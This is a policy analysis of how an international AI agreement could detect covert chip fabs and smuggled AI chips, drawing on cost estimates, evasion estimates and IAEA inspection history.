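Commercial fabs are expensive mainly because they are large. TSMC's latest $100 billion for Arizona will pay for at least four more fabs plus packaging plants, or at most $25 billion per fab (James 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). TSMC has now committed a total of $265 billion in the United States.

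A small line making 1,700 wafers a month would cost roughly $1 billion by two estimates. The first scales down TSMC's original 2020 plan for Arizona, which was to spend $12 billion on 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nm, or $600 million for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. The second assumes 150 tools at an average of $5 million each, or $750 million, plus perhaps $200 million for a building and its utilities. The average price is a guess, because an immersion scanner costs more than ten times as much and many cleaning tools cost far less.

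A thousand engineers at $100,000 a year would add $500 million over five years. A hidden HBM line with packaging might add another $2 billion, while ordinary memory would need only simple packaging. That brings the total to around $2 billion without HBM and $4 billion with it. Secrecy would add the cost of middlemen, duplicate machines and perhaps a tunnel. Even if this doubled the higher figure, the total would be about $8 billion, less than the $13 billion that Huawei's network spent on foreign tools in 2023 and 2024.

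Running the line would be cheap by comparison. At $10,000 a wafer, roughly what TSMC charges for 7 nm, 20,400 wafers a year would cost about $200 million, though SMIC's costs are probably higher. A declared fab that gave the same capacity to AI chips would lose roughly the same amount in sales. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports quarterly sales of $3 billion, so at that rate the loss would be under 2% of SMIC's yearly revenue. Customers are already short of wafers and would complain, but the loss would barely show in SMIC's accounts.

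Cost would deter a poor country or a criminal group, but not China. The main limits for China would be the years of work and the number of people who would have to keep quiet.

### Estimates of how many chips would escape

Three groups have published judgments about evasion, and it's easy to misread them as forecasts of secret production.

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that covert fabs can't make frontier chips today, without giving any figure for time, cost or output. They expect covert fabs to become feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. The 7 nm-class line described here is already simpler than a frontier fab, so they could be right about frontier chips and there would still be little assurance that a line like this couldn't be built secretly.

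Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate covers chips that already exist. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced so far, public evidence links 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is an upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and most of those chips probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has looked into.

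Aaron Scher of MIRI, lead author on its draft agreement, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. He is thinking of chips that owners hide before the agreement starts, or gaming processors that someone collects and modifies. He expects inspectors to catch effectively all new production, so his range includes almost no chips from a secret fab.

In Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. The project estimates that China could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. The diverted chips could include some made during that year, but they would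 come from known fabs. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the same work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as tracing 98.5% of existing chips.

Plan A assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so these percentages would amount to 200,000 to 2.8 million. The scenario gives the covert project about 500,000. But the world had only about 22 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so an earlier agreement would leave fewer chips to hide. The same percentages of that smaller stock are 22,000 to 310,000, which falls inside Scher's range. The two estimates therefore differ more in how many chips they assume will exist when an agreement begins than in how well they assume hiding works.

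Scher and colleagues considered regulating the largest clusters first and tightening the rules as intelligence services improved, but warned that this could give states more chances to hide chips.

None of the three estimates includes the output of a working secret fab. Alexander says the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A secret fab that took six years to build and deliver its first 100,000 chips could add another 400,000 H100-equivalents in the remaining four years of that decade, nearly doubling the 500,000 that Plan A gives the covert project.

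### Smuggling as the quicker way to cheat

A state could also smuggle in chips instead of making them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The annual total rose from about 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure equals almost five years of output from the hidden line.

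Epoch AI based its median on two estimates of the same trade. For one, it added up court cases and press reports about chips that went missing outside China, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the other, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close. The main weakness is the detection rate, for which Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a range of 10–80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate was 452,000.

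In the same data, one group of sales in 2025 brought in more than $1 billion for about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $23,000 each. Two brokers' deals in Epoch AI's list work out at $48,000 and $50,000 each. At these prices, a state would pay $2.3–5 billion for 100,000 H100-equivalents and get better chips than SMIC can make. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that SMIC's newest process still lags well behind its global peers in energy efficiency.

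Whether smuggling costs less than a secret fab depends on the quantity. The two cost the same at

N = F / (p − c)

where N is the number of H100-equivalents, F is the cost of setting up the fab, p is the smuggled price and c is the cost of each further chip from the fab, including its memory and server. With F at $4 billion and c at a guessed $8,000, N is about 95,000 at the highest smuggled price and 270,000 at the lowest. Smuggling is much cheaper for 10,000 chips, but a fab that ran for several years would eventually cost less per chip. The lasting advantage of smuggling is speed, because a broker can deliver in months.

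Smugglers also leave evidence. One $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see the equipment installed. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Shipping records seem to reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, that is less than a thousandth of the smuggling trade.

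Some hoarding would be legal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that American rules in early 2026 would have let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese fabs were expected to make that year. A government that foresaw an agreement could buy chips openly and then report only some of them.

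Smuggling would become harder once an agreement was in force. It works today because companies sell millions of chips to private buyers and rarely check on them afterward. CNAS (2025) recommends that exporters notify the US government when controlled chips change hands, and that chips include a way to verify that they are outside China. An agreement that tracked each chip from the fab would go further, since every smuggled chip would be missing from someone's declared stock. Tracking would not reveal chips from a secret fab, because they would never have been declared.

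Hidden chips also wear out. Scher knows of no good estimate of how fast AI chips fail, but if a tenth failed each year, a stockpile of 500,000 would shrink to about 295,000 in five years. By then, a secret fab begun on the day the agreement took effect could be starting to produce chips. A country could use the stockpile while it built the fab, then use the fab to replace chips as they failed, so inspectors who found hidden chips would have more reason to look for a hidden fab.

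## Combining evidence and inspecting a suspected site

Signs of a hidden fab might include a warm roof, a gap in the register of lithography scanners or an unusual delivery of photoresist. Each has innocent explanations, so inspectors would need several signs pointing to the same site to justify a visit. They would then have to find something there that the host country couldn't explain. The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear sites this way, and its first lead has nearly always come from a national intelligence agency.

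### How weak signs add up

The standard way to combine such signs is to multiply odds:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ …

where each L is how many times likelier a sign is at a hidden fab than at an ordinary factory. Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial buildings that could hold a small chip line, and one of them does. The odds for any given building start at about 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that a warm roof at night is 5 times likelier at a fab, regular nitrogen deliveries 10 times and newly hired process engineers 20 times. A building with all three signs has odds of 1 to 10, or a 9% chance of being the fab. A report from an insider, if it were 50 times likelier to come from a real fab, would raise the chance to 83%.

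The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent. A legacy fab has a warm roof, nitrogen deliveries and process engineers because it makes legacy chips, so even together these signs are not evidence of a secret line inside it. Inspectors would need evidence that legacy production doesn't explain, such as the delivery of a coating track for an immersion scanner to a fab that had declared no such scanner.

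The IAEA makes similar comparisons for each state about once a year. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), it checks the state's reports, inspectors' findings and all other information, including open sources, against each other. Its software collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day and tags each item by country, facility and stage of nuclear production. Analysts then correct the tags. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. A version for chipmaking could link a warehouse's purchase of acid scrubbers to its owner's advertisement for an etching engineer.

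### How secret nuclear sites came to light

| Site | First lead | Age when the IAEA learned of it | Working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | Intelligence that governments shared after the 1991 war | Several years | Yes, on a small scale |
| Natanz, Iran | Probably US intelligence, then a dissident group | One to two years | No |
| Fordow, Iran | Western intelligence, then a letter from Iran | At least two years | No |
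| Dair Alzour, Syria | Western intelligence | About seven years | No, Israel had already bombed it |
| New hall near Natanz | Iran's own announcement | Weeks at most | No |

The worst failure was in Iraq. IAEA inspectors visited its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research center twice a year, but these took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Inspectors at the time checked only what a state declared. Iraq was enriching uranium at Tarmiya and elsewhere at Tuwaitha, using calutrons, which separate isotopes with large magnets. The IAEA learned of this only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors.

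The first team found buildings that Iraq had stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, inspectors noticed a power supply much too large for that work and rows of identical electrical cabinets. As soon as they left the country, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the 1940s American calutron program studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya, and the next team set out to find the discs, which turned out to be calutron magnets.

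Iraq kept that team out of a military camp for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The team arrived at another camp without warning. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment. Days later Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

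Satellites missed a good deal in Iraq. During the bombing, Iraqi staff moved highly radioactive reactor fuel from Tuwaitha to a farm, and Iraq itself later revealed the location. A former inspector told PNNL, an American national laboratory that recorded interviews with IAEA veterans, that satellites did not detect the move.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists four states where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear sites: Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria. In the last three, intelligence agencies supplied all or most of the leads, and none of the main leads came from the IAEA's routine work. An Iranian dissident group is usually credited with exposing Natanz in 2002, but some analysts argue convincingly that American intelligence had told the IAEA first. Iran wrote to the IAEA about Fordow in 2009, reportedly because it had learned that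 Western agencies knew about the plant.

The Iranian leads came early enough, since neither plant had started enriching uranium. The Syrian lead came too late, because governments told the IAEA about the reactor in 2008, months after Israel had destroyed it. Governments share such tips voluntarily, and one that plans to bomb a site has reason to keep quiet. The record also includes only sites that someone found.

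### What the Additional Protocol added

Before the failure in Iraq, the IAEA could in theory demand a special inspection of an undeclared site. In practice it did so only when it already had credible evidence of a violation, and it never did so in Syria. In 1997, governments responded to the Iraqi failure with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that well over half of the states without nuclear weapons have since adopted.

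These states must also report on other buildings at nuclear sites, uranium mines, some research, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. An AI treaty could similarly require states to declare the plants that make scanners and lenses. The IAEA can visit almost any location with 24 hours' notice, but at a place the state hasn't declared, inspectors can only take samples at first. They can look around and use radiation detectors if the samples don't resolve the question. A state that can't provide access need only make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby location.

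Those limits make sense for uranium because a sample can reveal so much. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories look for particles of enriched uranium, which can survive years of cleaning. An AI chip fab leaves no equivalent evidence, because its traces of copper, fluoride and photoresist are also found at 28 nm fabs. The closest substitute is a fragment of a broken wafer, since an electron microscope would show how finely the fab had printed it, but inspectors would first have to find one. A chip treaty would therefore need to let them look around the site from the start.

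### Counting cars at Natanz

In July 2020 an explosion destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, and in September Iran announced that it was building a replacement inside a nearby mountain. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* describes how Stanford University analysts followed the work, using software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images taken between May 2018 and May 2021. The analysts dated the start of construction to between August 30 and September 14, 2020, and saw nine times as many vehicles over the next three months.

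Traffic fell in the spring of 2021, and the analysts concluded that Iran had mostly finished the main structure and might start assembling centrifuges in 18 to 24 months. But satellite images still showed construction there in 2025. The vehicle counts dated the start of construction to within about two weeks but were a poor guide to when the plant would open. The analysts also knew in advance where to look. The founder of the company that made the software once estimated that examining images of the whole Earth every day would take 8 million analysts.

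### A fab compared with a centrifuge plant

The figures for the centrifuge plant below are rough and assume 3,000 machines, about what Iran planned for Fordow.

| | Centrifuge plant | Chip line, 1,700 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | A few thousand m² | About 3,000 m² of cleanroom |
| Electricity | About 0.3 MW | Up to 6 MW |
| Supplies | A few tonnes of uranium a year | Two or three tankers of nitrogen a day, plus wafers, resist, gases and parts |
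| Staff | Perhaps 100 | A few hundred |
| Lasting trace | Uranium particles | Nothing unique to advanced chips |

A fab uses far more electricity than a centrifuge plant of similar size and needs constant deliveries, so it is easier to notice. It is harder to identify afterward, but inspectors could look for the machines themselves. Iraq could load the magnets from its uranium enrichment program onto trucks in hours, but even a small fab has about 150 tools plumbed and wired into the building. An operator could not remove them all in the few days between a warning and a visit.

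### From suspicion to a formal question

The first step is to compare a state's declaration with other records. Each state would list its fabs, their machines and what they make. Even a false list is useful because it commits the state to details that inspectors can check. Syria, for example, said it had bought a large amount of the mineral barite for radiation shielding in hospitals. The shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a reactor there. A chip inspector could compare declared machines with ASML's deliveries and declared buildings with satellite images.

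Insiders can give an exact address, which few other sources can. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives informants 10–30% of the penalties, and three people shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. But a Chinese engineer who reported a state fab to foreigners could face a treason charge, so a reward would be worth little without asylum for the engineer's family. The state might also cut workers off from the treaty body. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews with workers, which would also make it harder to tell who had reported a violation.

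*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project. Investigators could approach lithography engineers this way, though a real secret fab would probably recruit people its managers already knew.

The chance that at least one of n people talks within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−r·n·t)

where r is each person's chance of talking in a year. China's secret EUV project gives a crude estimate of r. If 3,000 people worked on it for five years before someone described it to reporters, r was about 1 in 15,000. A line with 300 staff would then have an 11% chance of leaking in six years. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 83%. The true rate is probably above the lower figure, because most of the engineers knew only their own part of the project and some may have talked to intelligence agencies.

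The treaty body would then ask the state to explain the site. States often give unsatisfactory answers. Iran, for example, told the IAEA that nothing had happened at one suspected location during a certain period, but commercial satellite images showed activity there. The request also warns the host, so satellites should photograph the site just before the request and every day afterward, because in Iraq the best evidence appeared when officials thought the inspectors had gone.

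### The challenge inspection

If the answer is unconvincing, the next step is a challenge inspection at short notice. This is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which lets any member state demand an inspection of any site in another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the host has no right to refuse and that no state has ever used the procedure. The paper suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants for similar AI inspections.

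Under the convention, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land, and can then take up to 108 hours to admit them to the site. Five days would be long enough to remove small objects, but might be short enough for inspecting a fab. Dismantling a scanner takes days at least, and inspectors can watch vehicles leave while they wait outside. Masks and wafers are easier to hide. A line that makes 1,700 wafers a month has about 5,100 in process, which weigh about 650 kg and would fit in one truck. Removing them would ruin many, because some steps must follow each other within hours, so the operator could lose up to three months of output.

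### Telling an advanced line from a legacy one

Inspectors would begin with the scanners. An EUV machine is too large to mistake for anything else, and Wasil and colleagues point out that finding one makes it fairly easy to tell what kind of chips a site can make. An immersion scanner is less conclusive because 28 nm fabs use them too. Inspectors could check its serial number against the register and read how many pulses its laser has fired. A 28 nm wafer needs only about a quarter as many immersion exposures as a 7 nm one, so a fab that claimed to make 1,700 wafers a month at 28 nm should use about 0.5 billion pulses a month, while making the same number at 7 nm would take about 2 billion.

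The number of scanners also limits output. One modern immersion machine running continuously could process about 5,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. At SMIC's reported yields, that would produce at most 290,000 H100-equivalents a year.

The other machines provide weaker evidence. An advanced line has more deposition and etching tools per wafer than a 28 nm line, but a row of etchers looks much the same in both, so inspectors would need an engineer who had run both kinds of line to judge the difference.

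A finished or half-finished wafer would settle whether the site makes advanced chips. Transistors at 14 nm and below have upright fins, while ordinary 28 nm transistors are flat. The tightest wires at 7 nm are less than half as far apart as those at 28 nm. Light microscopes can't resolve these patterns, but every modern fab has electron microscopes that can. Inspectors could use the host's instrument after testing it on a reference wafer with a known pattern. To keep the exact design secret, the host might agree to reveal only whether the spacing was below a set limit.

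Inspectors would also look for hidden rooms. IAEA teams compare a building with its declared plans and sometimes use equipment that detects underground spaces. Baker and colleagues propose similar checks at data centers. In a display plant or legacy fab, inspectors could follow the nitrogen pipes, exhaust ducts and power cables to see whether any served a room missing from the plans. Inspectors found the same kind of clue in the cabinets at Tarmiya.

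### False alarms, refusals and military secrets

False alarms would be common. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 factories, inspectors would have 100 innocent factories to inspect. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and at that rate 100 visits would take more than five years. A second, independent test that cleared 90% of these factories would leave about ten to inspect.

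A wrong accusation also damages the accuser's political credibility. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Washington negotiated access for months while sending large amounts of food aid, and in 1999 its inspectors found mostly empty tunnels. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of the revived nuclear program that American officials described, after 218 inspections at 141 Iraqi sites. The United States rejected that finding, invaded two weeks later, and found no such program.

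A state's refusal to allow an inspection is also evidence, though not proof. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council simply because it can't verify the state's compliance. It did so in 1993, when North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Reporting to the Council would not work well against China or the United States, which can both veto its actions. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests graduated consequences for violations of an AI agreement, such as tougher inspections or a suspension of market access. Other members of the agreement could impose these without the Council.

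A host might refuse an inspection for an honest reason, such as protecting the design of radar chips made at a military fab. But a treaty can't exempt military sites, because a country could hide a fab there, as Iraq hid uranium-enrichment magnets in army camps. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and switch off screens, as long as it tries to answer the inspectors' question in another way. Inspectors looking for a fab could ignore any room too small for a lithography scanner.

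### Whether inspections would find a hidden fab

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation, which is the optimists' best evidence. For undeclared fabs, the paper proposes combining satellites and other remote sensing with supplier reports and challenge inspections, and using human sources as a further check. If remote sensing, supplier reports and insiders each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a fab in time, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time.

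Almost all of the secret sites in this record were in states that had not yet adopted the Additional Protocol, so they are weak evidence of how well the protocol works against a determined cheater. The most dramatic inspections were also unusual. SIPRI (2023) stresses that the inspections of weapons programs in South Africa, Iraq and Libya had special mandates. In PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, a former inspector calls the conditions in Iraq "dream conditions for verification". No treaty partner would have that kind of access to China.

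China is also a harder target for spies. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad through a large procurement network, whereas China increasingly makes its own chipmaking tools.

Daley objects that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Access that shows compliance also exposes secrets, so states restrict it. The restrictions leave doubts, which opponents at home use to demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Harack and colleagues make the related point that proving something doesn't exist is much harder than proving that it does. No number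 of clean inspections would prove that China had no hidden fab.

Daley's argument is about AI training runs, where an inspector may need to learn how a laboratory works. It is weaker for fabs, because whether a building contains an immersion scanner is a much narrower question that a host can answer without revealing much else. Negotiators would still have to agree on how many inspections to allow and how much doubt to accept.

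The 88% estimate is more vulnerable because it treats the three methods as independent. A state that puts its secret line inside a declared legacy fab and equips it with Chinese tools could evade both satellites and foreign supplier reports. Only insiders could then reveal the line, and the chance of detection would fall to 50%, or lower if the staff were few and loyal. Inspectors could partly make up for this by visiting legacy fabs at random. If a country had 100 such fabs and inspectors chose 20 each year, they would have a 67% chance of visiting the one with the secret line within five years.
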